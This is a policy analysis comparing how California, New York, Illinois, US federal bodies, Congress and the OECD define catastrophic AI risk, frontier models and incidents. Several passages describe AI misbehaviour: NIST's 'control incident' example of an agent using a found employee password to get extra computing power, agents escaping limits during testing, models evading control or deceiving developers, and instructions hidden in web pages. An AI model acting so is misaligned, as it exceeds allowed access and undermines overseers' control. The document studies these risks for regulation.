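SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but didn't specify a number of casualties. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He asked for rules based on evidence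 and cited the guidance that NIST's AI Safety Institute was then writing.

Newsom then set up a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Among other things, it advised legislators to concentrate on dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. Wiener's new bill required transparency and did not ban any release. Its definition of catastrophic risk changed considerably over the summer, as two analyses by a legislative committee show. The July text, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still set the threshold at 100 casualties. New York's legislature had used almost the same threshold in June, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

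| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost share value |
| Pattern of events | No limit | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
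| Crimes by the model | With limited human intervention | With limited human intervention | Without meaningful human oversight |
| Cyberattacks | Not listed separately | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed |

California's final text sets a lower casualty threshold than its July draft but is narrower in most other ways. It drops the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which matters most for fraud. If a model acting on its own cheated 100,000 people out of $15,000 each over a year, for a total of $1.5 billion, the July draft would have covered this as a scheme. Under the final text, the developer could argue that there were 100,000 small incidents, since the statute does not define "incident".

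The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It listed the new exclusions and tighter definitions among the concessions, but not the change from 100 casualties to 50, which broadened the definition.

### How New York came to use the same words

Two charts by Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, compare the two states' laws before and after New York revised its law. The earlier chart, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, sets California's "catastrophic risk" beside New York's "critical harm". New York's version also had a strict test of causation. If a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence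 of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. California's casualty threshold of 50 is lower than New York's, so more risks qualify, although Gluck describes it as "higher".

Gluck's later chart, which has the same main title, describes the definitions as "Identical." The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, repeats California's definition and exclusions almost word for word, but spells out the numbers. It also adopts California's rule on share value and its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

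New York's definition became broader in some respects, since it now includes models that evade control and no longer has the strict causation test. But the law as a whole became weaker, because the amended version dropped the June version's ban on developers deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The change came from the governor, Kathy Hochul. When she signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. New York most likely chose California's wording over a more precise text of its own because California's law was already in place and covered many of the same companies.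 Hochul's complaint about vagueness doesn't explain the choice, since the June version already had figures for casualties and damage. Newsom had offered California's law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls New York's move a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

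The two states still attach different duties to the definition. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York can fine a large developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Only California's law protects whistleblowers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities.

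### Illinois joins in 2026

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the act uses the same compute and revenue tests. Like New York's amended act, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

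Illinois uses the shared definition but asks more of the same companies. Large developers there must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. This duty begins in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators considered annual audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53 before it passed.

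A developer can assess the same catastrophic risks for California, New York and Illinois, but it needs three sets of deadlines and procedures. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", which describes the definition more accurately than the "emerging patchwork" that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Congress could end this arrangement by passing one of the bills that would override state laws.

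### What standards can change

SB 53 refers to standards in two main places, and neither lets a standards body define catastrophic risk. The first requires each large developer to describe in its published framework how it "approaches" incorporating standards and the industry's agreed best practices. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" incorporating them, though Gluck thinks the difference in wording may have no practical effect. Neither state names a standard, so one developer could choose NIST's AI RMF and another ISO/IEC 42001, and both could comply. Their choice would affect only how they manage catastrophic risk, because each state's statute defines the term.

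The second is the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the department has no mandate to reconsider that definition's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

Federal law influences this review more than standards do. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal guidance, but it "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance, so the duty to align doesn't apply to it. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour a measure such as compute over tests of what a finished model can do.

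At each stage, legislators weakened the power to update definitions. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, in light of standards. Under the final law, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature decides.

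The California Department of Technology has not yet published a report. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it invited comments on the three terms until June 1, 2026. In August, the state's register of official reports listed the first report as due on January 1, 2027, and showed none filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) points out that a company that adapts someone else's downloadable model may have to count the compute used to train the original, even though the original developer may never have disclosed it. Under this rule, Airbnb could be classified as a frontier developer for adapting a large Chinese model for customer service. Curl suggests limiting the term to companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

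Curl's other concern is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and another 2 × 10^25 to train a small one on its outputs. The small model may be almost as capable, but its own training falls well below the threshold. Curl proposes counting the large model's compute as well. New York's June 2025 text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the state dropped that clause when it adopted California's wording.

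The threshold may also come to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the working group that numerical thresholds help to keep a law narrow but go out of date. They also discussed clauses that state a definition's purpose, which limits how officials can later change it. SB 53 has such clauses, including one that requires the department's recommendations to aim to keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier". This would justify raising the threshold as more companies pass it.

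California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it breaks state law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. NIST guidance could qualify if it contained such rules. New York has a similar provision. Legislators in both states were willing to let a federal document replace their reporting rules, but not their definitions of catastrophic risk.

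New York has left more room for change. Its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, and from 2028 its yearly report must include any updates it recommends to the act. These updates are not limited to three terms. The states' identical definitions could come to mean different things if New York's officials interpret "material" in a way that California's courts don't accept. A bill introduced in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would require the department to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The department would have to consider national and international standards and the laws of other jurisdictions. If the bill passed, those national and international standards could influence how much catastrophic risk New York tolerates, which the current laws leave to developers.

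### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The most obvious criticism of the definition is that its casualty threshold is arbitrary, since harm to 51 people is not importantly different from harm to 50. The drafting history supports this criticism, because California halved the figure within two months and the committee's list of amendments gives no reason. Any numerical threshold has this problem, but SB 53 reduces its effect in two ways. Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person as a critical safety incident. The statute also leaves other legal duties intact, so a developer whose model injures 45 people can still face claims under ordinary law.

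The main argument for numerical thresholds is that people can apply them. After a disaster, a California court could at least count the casualties and add up the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a different proposal, cites cybersecurity as a warning. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled the definition of which incidents companies had to report.

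SB 53's numerical thresholds for harm are less useful before a disaster than after one. Suppose evaluators put the chance of an attack using a certain model at 1 in 1,000 per year and think that one such attack in five would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The yearly chance of passing the threshold is then 1 in 5,000. The statute sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so the developer has to decide whether 1 in 5,000 is enough, and a court might later disagree. The terms "expert-level", "meaningful" and "materially contribute" also require judgement. The EU's Article 3(65) doesn't set a minimum probability either.

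A more serious objection is that the definition leaves out slow and diffuse harm. The committee's September analysis describes three kinds of risk from the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks include job losses, market concentration, loss of privacy and the failure of a model on which whole sectors depend. None of them fits easily into a single incident with more than 50 casualties. California's "catastrophic risk" leaves out most of what that report calls "systemic", although people often treat the two terms as near-synonyms. The definition does cover some non-physical harm, such as a model acting alone to steal $2 billion from a bank in one operation.

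Defenders of the law can reply that other harms need other laws. Arnold and Bernardo praised the working group for recognising that different risks call for different policies, and noted that rules on algorithmic discrimination concern different systems. A law on hiring software can cover a small discriminatory model that a law on frontier models would miss. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the limited scope, provided that California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. The argument for separate laws is a good reason to keep discrimination out of SB 53, but a weaker reason to leave out the failure of a widely used model. That danger comes from the large models SB 53 already covers, and a law on hiring or privacy would not address it.

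Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold, based on different measures, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. SB 53 partly follows the first piece of advice, because it uses compute and revenue to select developers, and casualties and damage to select risks. It does not follow the second, because the legislature set all those figures and each large developer sets its own thresholds for the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Two developers can therefore use the same California definition and still disagree about whether the same model poses a catastrophic risk.

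## The US federal government's thresholds and terms, 2025 to 2026

SB 53 requires California's officials to align their definition of a frontier model with a suitable one in federal law or regulation, if there is one. By December 2026 they had little to align with. The National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for setting a threshold for the most capable models, but the government had not made it public. NIST was publishing new definitions that used a new name for AI, but these concerned incidents and attacks, not how much harm counts as catastrophic. Several bills in Congress would give federal officials much more power to decide both which models meet a threshold and how much harm is catastrophic.

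### A focus on "demonstrable" risks

In June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the new mission narrowed the centre's work on risk. Its evaluators now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the centre's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026.

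NIST doesn't explain there what makes a risk demonstrable. The term could mean that the harm has already happened, or only that a test can show a model is capable of causing it. The examples suggest that a test is enough, since evaluators can measure how much a model helps with a chemical weapon without waiting for an attack.

This rule is workable for a laboratory that tests one model at a time, but it fits the financial sense of "systemic" badly. When many banks rely on one model, for instance, the danger comes from the number of banks, so testing the model alone could not demonstrate it. The examples also omit loss of control, although "such as" leaves room for it. NIST's own warning about unmeasured risks in the AI RMF is a good reason not to rely too much on the word "demonstrable".

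The centre works through voluntary agreements. It has arranged to evaluate frontier models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity risks before release, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also assesses foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

The centre also represents US interests abroad, where it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A European official who adopted one of its definitions would therefore be relying on an office instructed to resist some European rules. The definition might still be good, but the official would have reason to check whether it was narrow for technical or diplomatic reasons.

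### The "covered frontier model"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Much of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending government networks, hospitals and banks against hackers. Section 3 introduces a new category, the "covered frontier model", and works as follows:

- Several agencies maintain a classified benchmarking process that measures what AI models can do in cyber operations.
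- The director of the NSA determines how capable a model has to be before it counts as a covered frontier model.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
- If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together.

NIST has a small part in this. The agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, about the benchmark and the framework as a whole. The NSA director consults a shorter list of officials about the threshold. It includes the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but not NIST.

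Unlike every other category so far, this one depends on a single kind of ability, hacking. A model that could help a novice produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order also defined its category by dangerous abilities, but it included abilities other than hacking, and its compute threshold for reporting was public. The 2026 order contains no figure for compute, revenue, deaths or damage.

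The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. In practice, the arrangement may have become less voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It also reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If companies feel unable to refuse, the threshold matters nearly as much as a statutory one would.

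The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. CBS News (2026) found the framework still unpublished on September 10, as did Conner on October 13, when it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

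Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had already seen the framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish it. Open-source developers arguably need it most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that sells access to a model can restrict it later if the government objects.

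### Aligning with a secret threshold

The NSA could publish the kinds of attack its cyber benchmark tests for and the harm it wants to prevent without releasing the questions, much as school examiners publish a syllabus but keep the exam paper secret until the day. The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the questions. Once public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the scores then mean little. A published threshold would also reveal to a hostile government roughly which abilities worry the NSA.

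Suppose the benchmark had 200 tasks and the director set the threshold at 120. A developer whose model solved 60% of the tasks in its own benchmark would have to ask the government whether the model was covered. If the director then lowered the threshold to 80, more models would qualify, and outsiders couldn't tell whether models had become more dangerous or the threshold had changed. Compute is a much cruder measure, but anyone can see when a legislature raises a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

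Other legislatures have no text of a definition to copy. A legislature could define the term by reference, covering "any model that the director of the NSA has designated", but the reach of its law would depend on decisions it could not examine and might not even learn about. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not with foreign regulators or US states.

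California's officials can probably disregard the order's threshold. Their duty to align covers definitions in a federal law or regulation, but the order defines a covered frontier model only "for the purposes of this order". The officials must also consider whether developers would know in advance that a threshold applies to them and whether outsiders could verify it, and both would be difficult with a secret threshold based on a finished model's abilities.

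The EU faces a more practical difficulty. Conner's open questions include whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the European Commission could demand access to a model that the developer has agreed with Washington not to share. Nobody can tell whether this conflict is real without a copy of the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to the threshold, because even if the NSA set it sensibly, other governments would have to take that on trust.

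### From "artificial" to "super"

The administration was meanwhile renaming AI itself. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when President Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" that December and polled his followers on other options in September 2026. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would use "Super Intelligence", or SI, and that he hoped the world's would too.

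A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory executive branch documents. Agencies must use the new term as far as the law permits and must not "acknowledge" the old one.

The order did not change what the term covers. Its definition, quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, gives Super Intelligence the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters. In the technology industry, "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities.

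Someone comparing definitions can usually read "SI" in a federal document as "AI", but this is risky when a text is about superintelligence in the older sense. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the term as the president's order does would also cover spam filters, so its drafters would have to write a separate definition. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. The executive branch would then use the term for all AI, and Congress would use it only for the most advanced models.

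The order also asked the president's science adviser for a legal definition within 60 days, Stanciuc reported. The deadline was November 28. There was no public sign of a proposal by early December, and on December 6 Giella still gave only the statutory definition. Congress would have to amend the US Code to adopt any proposed definition.

Agencies have mostly complied. According to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. Old and new terms still appear together. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced 12 research projects to advance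 Super Intelligence, and half of the project descriptions contain "AI".

On September 30, the day after the president's order, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". The two governments still mean much the same thing by their different terms, but California's Department of Technology will have to search under both when it looks for federal guidance on frontier models.

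### What NIST now defines

NIST adopted the new vocabulary quickly. The centre became CAISSI, and NIST issued new publications in a "2400" series. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft on attacks against AI systems, is numbered SP 2400-102, while the earlier editions it builds on were numbered "NIST AI 100-2". A law or contract that cites the old series by number will not lead readers to the new draft.

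The most useful new definitions are in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which CAISSI wrote with the NSA and CISA in October. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, such as limiting an agent's network access, rehearsing a shutdown and notifying the government. It defines three terms:

- An **SI agent** is a system that can take in information from its environment and act on its own towards a goal.
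- An **SI control incident** occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which an operator limits a task or keeps human oversight.
- An **SI control near-miss** is an event that stops short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program, and the agent finds an employee's password and uses it to get more computing power. That would be a control incident if the action was significant. It would not be a control incident if the agent was following instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page, since NIST counts such actions as instructed. If a monitor stopped the agent as it was about to use the password, that would be a near-miss.

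NIST contrasts a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with its older definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to. An agent that moved a robot arm or made a payment without authorisation could cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

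The federal term also doesn't require anyone to be hurt, which makes it much wider than California's corresponding category, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. However, California's definition determines what a company must report by law, while the federal one is advice. NIST notes that severity will vary, but leaves severity scores to future work and asks organisations to set their own scoring in the meantime. None of the three terms specifies when an incident becomes a catastrophe.

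These definitions extend the centre's work beyond the examples in its mission. The list of "demonstrable" risks did not include loss of control, but sixteen months after the centre's relaunch there were federal terms for it. The most likely explanation is that agents had by then escaped their limits during training and testing, which made the risk easy to demonstrate.

NIST doesn't yet use incident terms uniformly. On November 2 it announced *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. In the report, "SI incidents" include attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A hacker who corrupted a model's training data would cause an SI incident in this sense, but not an SI control incident.

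Two drafts are open for comment. One, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST will take comments until December 18. It said in its announcement that it wanted to establish a common language that other standards could use, and the draft includes a glossary for this purpose. One of the five authors works for the UK's AI Security Institute, so the centre's duty to promote American standards has not stopped foreign experts from helping to write them.

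The other draft, SP 2400-801, deals with uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on November 24, and comments are due by February 22, 2027. Uplift studies are the most direct way to make a risk "demonstrable". A shared method would also help regulators everywhere compare results, although legislatures would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. An increase of five percentage points in one company's study is hard to compare with the same figure from another if the two recruited different novices or gave them different amounts of time.

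### Rival bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make that decision. A July 2026 Senate bill, posted on Senator Mark Warner's website, would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing of frontier models before release. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

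The bill's definition is nearly the core of President Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, without its conditions on training data, size and range of uses. A specialised protein model such as ESM3 could therefore qualify if it posed a serious enough biological risk. The bill also covers systems that combine several models. Biden's order covered models that were easy to modify for dangerous tasks, whereas the bill covers any that "could be modified", which could include a great many models given enough money and skill. The definition sets no compute threshold and no figure for what counts as a serious risk.

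The bill defines "critical infrastructure" by reference to another law, the USA Patriot Act of 2001.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act focuses more on what companies disclose. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, compares it with the Great American AI Act, a June draft that gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does. The FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, as New York does. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers, who would have to disclose their ultimate owners to the Department of Commerce.

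The FRONTIER Act takes the term "critical safety incident" from the state laws but defines it differently. According to the analysis, any of four events would count, three of which don't require harm. Under California's statute, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the exception is a model's deception of its developer. An incident could therefore qualify under the federal bill but not under California's statute. Readers who see the shared term in a crosswalk might assume that the definitions match.

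*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

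Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals as of early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, and let the government block dangerous models.

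| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Control over release | Commerce Secretary can block it | Licence required first | Government can block dangerous models |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval needed for each advanced model | No |

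These bills would let the government make more of the decisions about acceptable risk that the EU's code, SB 53 and the AI RMF leave to developers. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and would let the Commerce Secretary stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would also let NIST's centre, CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Companies probably share information with NIST partly because it is not a regulator, and they might be more guarded with an office that could slow their work. But an office with legal powers would depend less on their goodwill to get information.

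Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is long enough for several generations of models, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. No definition in these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a federal definition would not replace California's definition of catastrophic risk. It could still affect California indirectly, because a federal statute, unlike the NSA's threshold, would clearly trigger the duty to align the definition of a frontier model.

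### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in November 2026, gives NIST a more technical task. It objects that AI has "no common measuring stick". A few developers write their own rules for when a model becomes dangerous and how to respond, so regulators, examiners and courts have no standard to apply.

The proposed remedy is a set of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together within six months. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test the levels against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and check whether the safeguards matched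 the hazard level.

The proposal cites the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories as models for its scale. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the deadliest pathogens, which researchers handle in sealed suits or cabinets. The level depends mainly on the pathogen and the kind of work, so a laboratory can't choose a lower one by predicting that it will have no accidents. Biosafety levels are therefore based mainly on hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, whereas risk in NIST's sense also includes probability. A hazard scale is easier for officials to apply to rare disasters, whose probability is mostly guesswork.

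It would also fix a weakness in the EU's code of practice, which lets two providers with the same test result place their models in different tiers. With a common scale, like the one in the code's second draft, both models would be at the same level and need the same safeguards.

The comparison with nuclear material is less convincing. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and its properties don't change quickly. A model's abilities depend on the tools it can use, on later training and on how skilfully people prompt it, so a model at level 2 on release could behave like a level 3 model a few months later. The agencies would need a safety margin in each level or a rule for retesting models after release. Six months is also very little time, given that NIST's revision of the AI RMF, a much simpler task, has already taken more than sixteen months.

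A scale like this would be the first American text on the subject that other governments could adopt level by level, if the agencies published enough of it. It would closely match three of the four risks in the EU's code and the three kinds of conduct in California's definition. It would not cover the fourth European risk, harmful manipulation. It would also leave out discrimination, because the proposal limits oversight to national security.

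## Attempts at shared international definitions, 2019 to 2026

Several governments already share a legal definition of an "AI system". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, wrote it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. Versions of it now appear in EU, American and South Korean law. Similar efforts on serious AI risks have produced common lists of dangers and some common test methods, but no common threshold.

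### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and so influences its surroundings. Congress copied most of this into a law that took effect at the start of 2021. The definition is now 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which the president's "Super Intelligence" order relies on. The EU used the 2023 version for Article 3(1) of the AI Act.

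| | OECD, 2019 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same | Adds "content" | Adds "content" |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | Varies | Not mentioned | Varies | Varies, as part of the definition |
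| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Possible but not required |

The OECD said it dropped "human-defined" because a system's objectives can be implicit. ChatGPT, for example, acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it considers text and images a subset of the outputs already listed. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too.

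The American statute still has the 2019 wording. This makes little difference for chatbots if the OECD is right that "content" added nothing new. The words "human-defined objectives" could cause more trouble, because lawyers could dispute whether the statute covers an AI agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

The EU also changed the OECD's text slightly by moving autonomy into the definition itself. The OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, as something that varies between systems. According to a recital, an AI system has some independence from human involvement. A program with none would therefore fall outside the AI Act.

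The definition spread partly because it was already available, with some diplomatic support, when legislators needed one. OECD countries adopted it on May 22, 2019, in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

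The OECD also adjusted its text to suit legislators. It approved the revision on November 8, 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act, and hoped to align with the EU and Japan. Sun and colleagues describe the influence as mutual, since the OECD watched the Act develop while the Act's wording moved towards the OECD's.

Most importantly, governments gave up very little by agreeing to the definition. It imposes no duties, and an OECD memorandum quoted by Sun and colleagues leaves liability to each country. A government can adopt the definition and then regulate every AI system or none. A shared definition of catastrophic risk would be harder to negotiate, because changing its thresholds for deaths or damage changes what companies have to do.

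The shared definition is also less useful for laws on advanced AI than it looks, because those laws mostly regulate models. Sun and colleagues show that the OECD's meaning of "model" has changed over time. In 2019 it meant a representation of a system's environment, such as the part of a chess program that predicts how the board will look after a move. In 2022 the OECD merged this with the logic that turns inputs into outputs, which in the chess program would include choosing the move. By 2024 a single OECD document used "model" in five senses.

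California's SB 53 adds to the confusion by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which is nearly the OECD's definition of a system. If a developer changed only the filter that screens a chatbot's answers, it could say in the EU that the model was unchanged. This is less clear under California's definition, because the filter is arguably part of the "model".

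### Word lists and crosswalks

The EU and the United States tried to agree on a larger vocabulary through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials set up in 2021. In May 2023 its experts published a list of 65 AI terms, with definitions taken or adapted largely from existing documents, and they expanded it in April 2024. The list gave officials and engineers a common meaning for technical terms such as "machine learning", but it had no legal force, and neither side promised to use the definitions in its laws. The first edition also came too early to influence the AI Act's wording on systemic risk, which negotiators settled six months later.

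NIST took a different approach with its crosswalks, which leave each framework's wording alone and match the parts that deal with the same subject. It published one with a late draft of ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's guidance on AI risk, in January 2023, and later added one for ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has followed the ISO guidance can use the crosswalk to see how much of the AI RMF it has already covered. This saves work, but a match in a crosswalk tells the reader only that two passages concern the same subject. A row for the word "risk" would look like this:

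| Term | ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds | NIST's AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
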